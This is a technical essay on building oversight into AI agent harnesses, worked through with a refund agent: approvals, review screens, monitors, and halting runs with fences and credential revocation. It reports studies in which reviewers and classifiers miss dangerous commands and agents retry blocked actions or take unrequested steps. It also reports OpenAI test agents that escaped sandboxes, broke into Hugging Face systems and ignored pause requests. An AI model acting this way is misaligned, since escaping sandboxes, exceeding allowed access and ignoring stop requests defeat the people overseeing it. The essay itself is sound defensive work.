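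The harness should create the key. A developer's blog, tianpan.co (2026), warns against computing it from the model's output. When a model repeats a request, it may round the amount differently or change a word in the memo, which would produce a new key and a second payment. For the refund agent, the harness could combine the run's identifier with the identifier of the duplicate charge, which it reads from the payment system. A reworded request would then carry the same key. The payment company Stripe returns an error if a known key arrives with different details, so the customer would not get a second refund.

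Keys can expire during a long pause. Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and then treats a request with the same key as new. If the faulty node pays on Friday and the clerk approves the mail on Monday, the key may be gone and the node's second pass could pay again. For requests whose outcome is unknown, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises retrying with the same key for 24 hours and then finding out what happened before doing anything else. A harness that resumes an old run should do the same.

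Stripe also won't refund a charge that has already been fully refunded, which would stop a second $80 refund of the same $80 charge. It wouldn't stop repeated partial refunds, so a $20 goodwill payment could go out four times before the $80 was fully refunded.

### An approval that comes too late

Suppose the agent asks at 8 a.m. whether it may refund $80 for order 1182. At 11 a.m. the customer phones, and a colleague refunds her by hand. At 5 p.m. a clerk working through her list approves the agent's request. The approval is genuine, and the refund was correct when the agent proposed it. An idempotency key doesn't prevent the second refund, because the colleague's refund didn't carry the agent's key.

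To catch this, the payment system has to check the facts when it pays. *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, from the online-shop software company Wix, describes a simple version. A refund request can state how much of the charge the shop has already returned, and the server rejects the request if the figure is wrong. Here, the harness would send $0, the figure from eight o'clock, and the server would find $80 and reject the refund.

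This only works if the harness sends the old figure. If the harness looked up the current figure just before paying, it would send $80, the figures would match, and the customer would get a second refund.

The check also has to cover the right facts. Wix compares the refunds for a single charge, but this customer was charged twice. If the colleague refunded the first charge and the agent asks to refund the second, the server finds that $0 of the second charge has been refunded, as expected, and issues the refund. The customer then gets both charges back. The shop should therefore check that nobody has refunded any part of order 1182.

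Checking and paying in separate steps leaves a gap in which a colleague can still make a refund. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a program that read the current state, checked it and then made its change. When they forced another change into the gap, unsafe changes went through in 45.5% of trials, as many as with no check. When they left the timing to chance, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe. The gap disappears if the payment system checks and pays in one operation, as described earlier.

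An approval can also apply to later actions. OpenAI's software lets a person approve either one call or all later calls of that kind. In an example from Strands Agents, once a person answers "trust", the agent no longer asks before deleting files, whichever files they are. If the refund agent worked this way, giving that answer for a refund on order 1182 would also approve a later refund to a stranger's card.

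### How often a check stops a safe action

Most changes during a pause are harmless. The customer might correct her phone number, and blocking the refund because her record has changed would waste a clerk's time. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 16 routine operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. While each operation was pending, they made a change that either made it unsafe or left it safe. They compared three checks, each built into the database command that carried out the operation.

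| Check | Blocks the action if | Blocked after a harmless change | Unsafe actions, all trials | Safely completed, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Any change | Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Version | The record that the agent read has changed | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Conditions | A stated condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

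The version check blocks whenever the record has changed, so the 80% is the share of harmless changes that touched the record. The researchers chose that share, so it doesn't predict the rate in other systems. In a busier simulation with 16 programs making changes at random times, the check needlessly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when few of the changes were harmless and 45.5% when most were. The agents in that simulation waited less than a second before acting. Over nine hours, an active customer's record could easily change several times.

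The condition check's perfect score covers only dangers for which the researchers had written a condition. When they added five others, including an approval that expired while the action was pending, the condition check missed all five and the version check stopped three. The version check's false alarms therefore come with some protection against problems that the developer forgot to list.

The shop can use both. Its conditions might be that nobody has refunded the order, the card is still in the customer's record, the amount matches what the clerk approved, and the approval hasn't expired. If any condition fails, the payment system refuses the refund. If they all hold but the record has changed in some other way, the harness could pay an $80 refund but ask the clerk again about an $800 one.

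The harness should store the version number itself when it reads the record. In replays, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes when the check used the number the model had copied into its request, and none did when it used the number the harness had stored. One small model, Phi-4-mini, miscopied the number in 43.7% of its requests, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record.

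### When only one branch pauses

An agent may request several refunds at once, of which only the largest needs a clerk's approval. The Python version of Strands Agents runs the other calls in the batch while that one waits. The TypeScript version keeps the results of finished calls and runs only the rest when the agent resumes. ADK does the same for parallel sub-agents, so a finished branch doesn't run again.

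Code attached to the batch may still run twice. In Strands Agents, the after-batch hook fires once when the run pauses and again when it resumes. If that hook emails the accounts department, it can send two emails about the same batch.

Several branches can also wait for answers at the same time, and LangChain tells developers to match each answer to the identifier of its question. Within a single node, however, LangGraph matches answers to questions by order, so the node must ask the same questions in the same order each time it runs. Suppose a node asks whether to refund order 1182 and then order 1183. The clerk approves the first refund, but someone closes order 1182 before the node restarts, so the node skips that question. LangGraph then applies the approval for order 1182 to the question about order 1183.

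AG-UI requires the application to answer all of a run's open questions together. If two clerks each have to answer a question about a different refund in the same run, and one is on holiday, the other's refund waits too. The application can cancel the unanswered question so the other refund can proceed, or the shop can give each refund its own run from the start.

### When nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer. That prevents a wrong payment, but it leaves the customer without her money or a reply. In an example from Cloudflare, the application sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. In another example, the wait ends after seven days. Waiting uses few resources, because Cloudflare's software can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running.

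Silence shouldn't count as approval, since the harness paused the refund to get a person's decision. AG-UI's *Interrupts and Resume*, a draft of the protocol's version 1.0, also bars the application from answering a question after it has expired. The application must instead mark the question as abandoned before the run can continue. A late approval then can't trigger a payment, and if the refund is still due, the agent has to ask again with current facts.

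If the question about order 1182 had expired after four hours, the approval at five o'clock would have had no effect. But an expiry time doesn't replace the check on the facts, because the colleague could have paid ten minutes after the agent asked.

The shop might remind the clerk after an hour, ask a second clerk after three hours and let the question expire when the office closes. The harness should then tell the agent that nobody answered, so the agent can tell the employee that the refund is still open. If the harness returned only a refusal, the agent might tell the customer that the shop had rejected her claim.

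### Correcting a run without pausing it

Someone watching a run can correct some mistakes by sending a message, without stopping the run or having to save and restore anything. If the employee notices at step 3 that the customer also wants a receipt, the harness can add her message to the model's input before the next call. The draft version of AG-UI has no channel for such messages during a run, so an application that relies on it alone has to let the run end and put the correction in the next one.

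A correction affects only what the model writes afterwards. If the model has already requested the refund, the harness has to cancel that request before passing on the correction. In Strands Agents, a hook can cancel a call and give the agent a message explaining why, for example that a colleague refunded order 1182 at eleven.

The wording of that message matters. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that a change had made unsafe, and varied what the agent learned about the reason. Over 1,839 blocks, the share in which the agent attempted the action again was:

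| What the agent received | Attempted the action again |
|---|---|
| A notice that the record had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of it | 48.2% |
| The same notice with the current state | 26.6% |
| A notice that a condition had failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
| The condition that had failed and its current value | 1.6% |

The models were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, so a stronger agent may need less explanation. The last improvement was also smaller than the five percentage points the researchers set in advance as meaningful. Still, a message such as "order 1182 already has a refund of $80" is no harder to generate than "the record has changed".

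Even with the best message, the agents sometimes tried again, so a correction that limits what the agent may do should also change a rule. If the employee writes that the customer should get only $60, the harness should add her words to the text and lower the run's refund limit to $60. As with approvals, the message must come from a logged-in employee.

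## What a person needs in order to review a paused run

Pausing a run prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses the harmful actions. Most agent products have relied on permission prompts for this decision, which show one proposed action and wait for a yes or no. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026 on how people handle these prompts, most participants approved a dangerous command.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Anthropic also tested Claude Code's auto mode classifier, the second model described earlier, on the same commands.

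| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both in sequence would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since testers who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts.

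The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and people might read more carefully when their own database is at stake. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier for the classifier to catch. The classifier did much worse in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where the limits were usually unstated. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation, but is concerned about the 11% it misses and wants more independent evidence.

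Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

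### Fewer and larger questions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, because if one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But when Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. People might catch more harm if the software asked them about whole plans instead of single commands, but these rates alone don't establish that.

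The two rates don't establish that. A user can reject a plan because she prefers another design or forgot to mention a requirement, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have caused damage. Nobody has put a dangerous step into those plans to test whether users notice it. The 39% rate does show that users engage with plans enough to want changes, which they rarely do with commands.

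Other evidence on plans is less encouraging. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or just passed them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

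A plan also leaves out details that matter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. The refund agent's plan might read "check the charges, refund the duplicate, tell the customer". Any clerk would approve that plan without seeing the card number, which appears only at step 4.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. The third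 group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Who decided what to ask | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; every action needed approval | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of its decisions. Its members then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Yan can't say why the rates differ. The comparison also isn't a clean experiment, because Yan recruited some of the third group separately. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will scrutinise each prompt properly if they see fewer of them.

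For the refund agent, this suggests asking each person only about what they can judge. The employee can approve the plan, because she knows what she wants for the customer. Code should compare the card numbers whether or not anyone approved the plan, and a clerk should see the exact refund if the comparison fails.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who use agents a lot tend to move away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. (A turn here is the whole stretch of work from when Claude starts until it stops.)

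Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users interrupt more because they supervise the agent differently. New users check each action beforehand and have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and the product's default settings push newcomers towards approving each step. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. They changed the requirements in only a few percent.

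Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval before an action.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. In its view, the important thing is that someone is in a position to intervene. That standard is reasonable for software, where a developer can test the result before releasing it, but it works poorly for the refund agent. The agent's whole run takes less than half a minute, so a clerk watching it would have a few seconds to notice the wrong card before the money left.

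People are also less reliable at watching an agent than they feel they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began by studying 12 people's everyday use of AI, reports that their oversight often lapsed without their being aware of it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when an attacker had turned the agent against them. When money is involved, the harness therefore has to pause the run for review.

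### How OpenAI has users review a paused conversation

OpenAI now does this in its own products. When its monitoring of Astra models suggests that an agent has misread its instructions, it can pause or end the conversation in ChatGPT, Codex or a customer's own software. The typical cases involve sensitive data or destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the user should:

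1. Open "Review findings" and read the explanation.
2. Compare it with what they intended and with the agent's recent actions, checking the changes, tool calls and outputs where necessary.
3. Leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether it is safe to go on.
4. Let the conversation continue, if the product offers that option and the actions were in fact safe and in line with the instructions.

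The monitoring stays on after the user continues, so it can pause the conversation again.

This is a better question than "Allow this command?" because users know what they meant. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, says that a flag calls for review but doesn't establish that the agent did anything wrong. But the reviewer isn't always the user who gave the instruction. At the shop, an employee starts the refund run and a clerk reviews it, so the clerk needs to see the employee's exact words.

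Some users get no detailed explanation. On mobile devices, and for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, the conversation may end with no way to resume it. OpenAI then recommends reviewing the work already done. Developers who use Astra through the API, the interface for other companies' software, receive an error code and can't resume the conversation either. They can retrieve an alert, but the reason it gives is either blank or only a category of concern.

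In those cases, the developer's own records may be the only evidence of what happened. OpenAI advises developers to keep the identifiers, tool calls and application records, and to show the person responsible for the task what is known. Because the monitoring is asynchronous, the reviewer also needs to know which actions have already happened and which are still waiting. If the refund has already gone out, the clerk should be told how to recover the money instead of being asked to approve or reject the refund.

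### What helps a reviewer decide

Most approval prompts show far less than this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, notes that the typical prompt in real products is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved an action without being able to see what it would do. Approving a routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py`, for example, allows whatever that script does.

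Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to give a reviewer more information in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier copying.

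Eighty volunteers, 20 per screen, each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
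| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising the facts may have helped further, but with so few participants, the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The final screen did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Real reviewers will rarely see as many bad requests as these volunteers did, so they may pay less attention.

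These rates affect the choice between blocking and pausing. The earlier cost comparison assumed that a clerk lets through 5% of the wrong refunds, which now looks optimistic. At 24%, pausing is cheaper than blocking only for flagged refunds above about $400, instead of $96. At 55%, pausing is never cheaper, because the comparison assumed that a block lets through only 30%, so a shop with a poor review screen would do better to block flagged refunds than to ask the clerk.

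A clearer display can also mislead a reviewer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a redesigned display helped 12 participants find an agent's errors faster but didn't make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

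The facts on the screen should therefore come from the systems themselves, and the reviewer should be able to check each one quickly. Li and colleagues similarly concluded that warnings work best when they interrupt the person's task and take little effort to verify.

### A review screen for the refund agent

Suppose the customer's mail asks for her refund on a new card, and the agent proposes to pay it. The harness pauses the run before step 4, and the clerk sees this:

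| Part of the screen | What the clerk reads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refund $80 for order 1182 to the card ending in 7719 | The waiting tool call |
| Reason for the pause | This card is not in the customer's record. The only card there ends in 4402 | The rule that paused the run |
| Relevant history | The employee wrote: "She was charged twice for order 1182. Please refund the duplicate." The record shows two $80 charges to card 4402. The request to use card 7719 comes only from the customer's mail | The recorded instruction and tool results, each with a link |
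| Effect if approved | $80 goes to a card that the shop has never charged. Nobody has refunded any part of this order so far | The payment system, with the time of the lookup |
| What can be undone | The shop can't cancel the refund once it is paid. The agent has not paid or mailed anyone yet | The developer's description of the tool, and the run's log |
| Available answers | Pay card 4402 instead; pay card 7719 after phoning the customer; refuse this request; take the order away from the agent; leave it undecided | The harness |

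The reason given for the pause is a fact the clerk can check, not a verdict such as "suspected fraud". A verdict would encourage the clerk to agree with the monitor, and under the assumptions used earlier, five out of six flags are false. Hossain and colleagues' screen likewise described what an action would do and left the reviewer to compare it with the instruction.

The screen leaves out the agent's own explanation because it could mislead the clerk just as it could mislead a judge. The clerk can open the mail, but the screen should label it as the customer's text. The phone number should come from the record, since an impostor could put a different one in the mail.

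The prompt should show on a separate line whether an action can be undone. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts show whether an action can be reversed and how, because deleting a file that has a backup is much less serious than deleting the only copy. In the survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges more carefully, but reviewers often can't tell from a command alone how bad a mistake would be.

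The clerk can refuse one request or take the whole order away from the agent. Salerno and colleagues describe a user who refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking but kept working. The user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. If the clerk refuses only this request, the agent may propose card 4402. If she takes the order away, the harness refuses every further refund for order 1182. If she doesn't decide, nothing is paid. If she approves, the payment system still has to check that the facts haven't changed.

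The shop can test the screen the way Anthropic tested its participants. It could occasionally show a clerk a fake bad refund request that can't move any money, and record whether she refuses it. The shop would then learn how many bad refunds its clerks let through, and the tests would keep bad requests from becoming so rare that nobody expects one.

### Where a person should still approve

Both companies still recommend human approval for the actions that could do the most harm, and OpenAI does so even where its monitoring is running. This advice may seem odd, given that people in one study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

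But the study measured people clicking through prompts in the middle of other work. A reviewer who handles a few cases a day, with the evidence in front of her, is more likely to judge them correctly. She can also find out things that no system has recorded. For example, she may be able to confirm by phone whether a customer has a new card, while the monitor can only estimate how likely that is.

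A reviewer would also catch some of the dangerous actions that the classifier misses. If reviewers approved 24% of the dangerous actions that got past the classifier, the combined miss rate would fall from 11% to less than 3%. In practice it would probably fall less, because reviewers tend to miss the same cases as the classifier. Anthropic's testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed.

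However, human approval is too expensive to use for everything. Under the earlier assumptions, a refund that the monitor hasn't flagged has about a 1 in 5,900 chance of being a mistake. A clerk's review costs $6, so even if she caught 95% of the mistakes, it would pay for itself only on refunds above roughly $37,000. These odds describe ordinary traffic, and they no longer apply if someone finds a kind of request that the monitor always misses and repeats it.

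The shop therefore has little reason to make a clerk approve every $80 refund, but it should require approval when the total is large, as well as when a single payment is. If an employee asks the agent to refund 500 customers $80 each after an outage, no single refund would need approval, but together they come to $40,000. The harness should pause before the first refund and show the clerk the whole list.

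## Halting a run so that its effects stop

A clerk who rejects a refund awaiting approval has nothing to clean up, because the harness never sent it. Halting a run partway through is harder. By then the agent may have started programs, given work to sub-agents and sent requests to other companies' systems, and all of these can continue after the model stops.

### Four events that people call "stopping"

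1. A person or a monitor orders the stop.
2. The model stops producing output.
3. The programs and sub-agents that the run started stop.
4. Outside systems stop acting on the run's requests.

These events can be seconds or hours apart, and a status message such as "cancelled" may refer to any of them.

Suppose the shop keeps a ledger in which every refund must appear. After each payment, the refund tool starts a small program that waits for the payment system's receipt and then writes the ledger entry. The agent has also given the confirmation mail to a sub-agent. An employee presses "stop" just after the $80 for order 1182 has gone out. With invented times, the halt might go like this:

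| Time | Event | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The employee orders the stop | The model can request another tool call |
| 14:00:02 | The harness closes its connection to the model | The ledger program is still waiting for the receipt, and the sub-agent is still writing the mail |
| 14:00:05 | The harness ends the ledger program and the sub-agent | The sub-agent sent its mail a second earlier, and the mail is in the mail server's queue |
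| 14:01:00 | The mail server deletes the queued mail, and every system refuses further requests from the run | Nothing new from this run |

The halt has worked, but the ledger still shows two charges and no refund, even though the customer has her $80. A clerk who relies on the ledger might refund her again the next morning.

Even stopping the model's side of a run is easy to get wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes that after a stop, the harness should start no new tool and send no new request. Joshi's own harness passed its scripted tests of this rule but failed the wider checklist item on stopping. Joshi also describes a harness that started a command before the model's reply was complete. The reply then broke off, and in such a case the command can keep running under an identifier the model never received, so the agent can't stop it.

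### What a framework's cancel command leaves running

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop commands of six open-source agent frameworks. The tests used small fixed programs and no language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. A framework failed the cancellation test if a tool's side effect happened after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. All six failed with at least one type of tool.

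The type of tool matters because a framework can often interrupt code only where that code gives up control. In Python, an asynchronous tool gives up control whenever it waits, for example for a reply from the payment system, so the framework can cancel it then. Such tools stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. A blocking tool keeps its thread busy while it waits, and the framework can't interrupt the thread. In all five Python frameworks, the blocking tool still took effect after the cancellation. In LangGraph's JavaScript version, even the asynchronous tool finished its work, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt a pending operation of this kind.

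Whether the employee can stop a refund that is already under way may therefore depend on how a developer happened to write the refund tool. The frameworks also differ in what happens when a tool exceeds a time limit:

| Framework | After the time limit |
|---|---|
| LlamaIndex Workflows | The effect doesn't happen |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Asynchronous tools stop, and the software refuses to accept a time limit for a blocking tool |
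| CrewAI | The software reports the timeout only once the tool has finished and the effect has happened |
| LangGraph (both versions) and Microsoft Agent Framework | The program reports a timeout, and the effect happens afterwards |

A shop that retried a refund after such a timeout could pay twice, unless the requests shared an idempotency key.

*Nexus* (2026) measured how much work a cancelled task can still do. Each test task had twelve stages, wrote a record at each one, and was cancelled after the third record. In 12 runs, the task checked for a cancellation before every write and always stopped at stage three. In 12 other runs without this check, it completed all twelve stages every time, making eight or nine of the writes after the software had confirmed the cancellation.

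A check just before the payment is therefore worth adding to the refund tool. But this approach protects only the tools whose developers remembered to add a check, and it can't recall a payment request that the tool has already sent.

### Stopping sub-agents

The most direct way to stop a team of agents is to give them a shared stop signal. In *Sema Code* (2026), a framework for coding agents, the main agent and its sub-agents have separate histories but share one abort signal. Sub-agents can't start other sub-agents, so the signal has only one level to reach. *Agentao* (2026) passes a cancellation on to every tool that supports it and records an outcome for each cancelled call, so the log doesn't contain calls that started and apparently never ended.

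Cancelling one sub-agent can cause another to start. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which cancelling a sub-agent's task kills its process and marks the result as cancelled. Any task waiting for that result then proceeds. If the shop's mail sub-agent is waiting for the refund sub-agent, cancelling the refund could cause the mail sub-agent to send a confirmation of it. The harness should cancel the waiting tasks first.

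A sub-agent on another company's server is harder to stop. The Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, both treat a cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out, so an acknowledgement confirms only that the request arrived. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, consider this treatment reasonable because the remote work may already be irreversible.

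The harness also has to know which agents to stop. If one agent reads a wrong card number in an email and passes it to two others, halting the first agent leaves the other two with the number. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a smart-home service. A planning agent issued a schedule with a corrupted entry, and an assistant that read the schedule then gave wrong commands to a lamp. An unrelated agent controlled two other devices.

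Blocking the schedule was enough if the alert came before the assistant had read it. If the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, blocking the schedule prevented none of the 13 wrong lamp commands that followed in an average run. Blocking all device commands prevented those 13, but it also blocked the unrelated agent's 10 proper commands. Airlock records what each agent has read and stops every agent that the corrupted entry has reached. It prevented all 13 wrong commands and let all 10 proper ones through.

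Emptying the queues would have achieved little in the seven other workflows that Zhan and colleagues tested. When the alert came, the agents had issued only 1 of the 76 preventable actions, and the other 75 would have come from work that hadn't started yet. Airlock depends on all messages between agents passing through its software, and on an alert that points to the right source.

### Ending whole process groups

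When a harness runs a command, the operating system creates a process, which can start further processes. Ending the first process doesn't automatically end the others. The ledger program could therefore keep running after the refund tool that started it has ended.

Unix-like systems let a harness put a command and everything it starts into a process group, then signal the whole group at once. The harness can first send SIGTERM, which gives each program a chance to finish up and exit. A ledger program, for example, could use that time to close its file properly, but a program can also ignore the signal. A few seconds later, the harness can send SIGKILL, which no program can ignore.

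Background services often leave the process group of the program that launched them, so they miss both signals. If the run has its own container or virtual machine, shutting that down stops them more reliably. Neither method stops a process on another machine.

### Withdrawing credentials

The run's credentials stay valid after its processes end, and another program might hold a copy. The shop can withdraw them without disrupting other runs only if each run has its own. If all the shop's agents log in to the payment system with one password, withdrawing it stops every refund in the shop.

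Credentials can also expire on their own. Suppose a refund run receives a credential that is valid for one minute, and a separate control program renews it while the run is allowed to continue. If the stop order gets lost or the control program crashes, the run loses access within a minute. The drawback is that a crashed control program also stops every healthy run.

Zhu and Wang explain why none of the usual signs of a stop is enough. For the refund agent, their argument looks like this:

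| What the shop observes | What could still happen |
|---|---|
| The sub-agent's server acknowledges the cancellation | Work already in its queue goes ahead |
| The agent's process has ended | Remote sub-agents and scheduled jobs carry on |
| The login service has withdrawn the credential | The payment system completes a request it accepted earlier, or a job uses a second credential that the first one created |

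A refund can still be pending after the controller has received a successful cancellation, withdrawn the agent's token and seen the process exit. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that, before these steps, has placed a message in a durable queue and reserved something with a provider. After the process exits, a remote worker picks up the message and turns the reservation into a real transaction.

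### Refusing late writes at the receiving end

The remaining place to stop a late request is where it would take effect. The shop could put a small program, called a gate, in front of the payment system, the ledger and the mail server, and give only the gate the credentials for them.

1. The harness registers each run with the gate under a number, say 57.
2. Every refund, ledger entry and mail carries that number.
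3. The stop order goes to the gate, which marks run 57 as closed.
4. The gate refuses every later request with that number, whichever program sends it.

A fence is a barrier in the receiving system that refuses requests from a halted run, so a forgotten sub-agent can keep requesting refunds without moving any money. Zhu and Wang tested this with a side effect that was already scheduled when the stop came. Without a fence, the receiving system accepted the effect in both trials that used only a cancellation and in one where the controller had stopped issuing new permissions. With a fence, it refused the effect in all four trials, including one after a restart and one with a request from an outdated process. These trials were scripted and used no real providers, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often late effects occur.

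Khan built SoundGate, a gate that holds back side effects while a person decides, drops those the person rejects, ignores repeats and refuses anything from a cancelled run. It prevented every violation Khan had measured in the six frameworks and added about one millisecond to each write. It could process about 12,000 requests per second while saving each decision to disk. In retail tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, it refused no legitimate writes.

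SoundGate also helps with pauses. Five of the frameworks can ask a person for approval before a tool runs, and in all five, another tool call from the same step could take effect while the person was still deciding. When Khan ran real models on unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In the tests on LangGraph, it never happened when SoundGate handled the side effects. These tasks were written to make the problem possible. It didn't arise in ordinary τ-bench conversations, because the models made their changes one at a time.

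SoundGate's guarantee holds only if every side effect passes through the gate. Khan describes ways to use the operating system to enforce this for network traffic, but a malicious tool could still bypass the gate through shared files or memory. The gate also can't withdraw a request it has already let through. If the stop arrives while the payment system is processing the $80 refund, the gate must list that refund as undecided until the payment system responds.

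Zhu and Wang's protocol accounts for this uncertainty by reporting that a run's authority has ended, that it hasn't, or that the evidence is insufficient. It never treats a missing answer as a success. The shop's dashboard should likewise show "stopping" until every request the gate let through has a known outcome.

The systems in this section apply these measures in different orders. AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) summarises a sequence by Barri and Peddinti, but gives no measurements of how well it works. The sequence withdraws the permissions of the whole tree of agents, cancels the main agent, then the sub-agents, fences the storage, and finally collects evidence that everything has ended. Withdrawing permissions first makes sense because a sub-agent could otherwise start new sub-agents before the cancellation reaches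 it.

Zhu and Wang install the fences earlier, right after they stop new permissions from being issued. That order suits the shop better because closing run 57 at the gate takes only one change, and no leftover process can then pay anyone while the harness looks for them.

The fence would also block the ledger entry still needed for order 1182. The shop could exempt ledger entries, but a hijacked run could then falsify the books after being halted. It is safer to block the entry and have a separate program add it later from the payment system's records.

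### Why the stop must work without the agent

The employee could send the agent a message telling it to stop. That would often work, but the model reads the message only at its next call, and nothing forces it to comply. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in which compliance was uneven. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got out of their sandboxes and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. When one agent messaged the others to hold, some waited for its permission to go on. Another agent complained that those working on the same target had ignored its requests to pause.

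Those requests came from other agents rather than OpenAI's staff, so the models might have answered a person differently. But the requests do show that when a request is made in text, the model reading it decides whether to comply.

The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so they could have interfered with a stop program running there. The refund agent has only four narrow tools and could hardly do this, but an agent that runs arbitrary commands should have no access to the machine, credentials or settings of the system meant to stop it.

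Ordinary failures are another reason to keep the stop outside the agent's process. A process that hangs can't run its own stop function, and one that runs out of memory may crash before it can signal its sub-agents. Khan makes a similar argument for an external gate. The framework's own control flow failed in the tests, so a safeguard that relies on it can fail with it.

### How OpenAI's API stops an agent

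OpenAI can stop another company's agent from its own side, using the monitoring it added for its Astra models. Whether it does so automatically depends on how the company's software calls the model:

| How the software calls the model | Does OpenAI monitor it? | Can OpenAI stop it automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with reasoning that persists between calls, a WebSocket connection (one that stays open) or OpenAI's own shortening of the history | Yes | Yes |
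| Responses API with none of these | Yes, and it can send alerts | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

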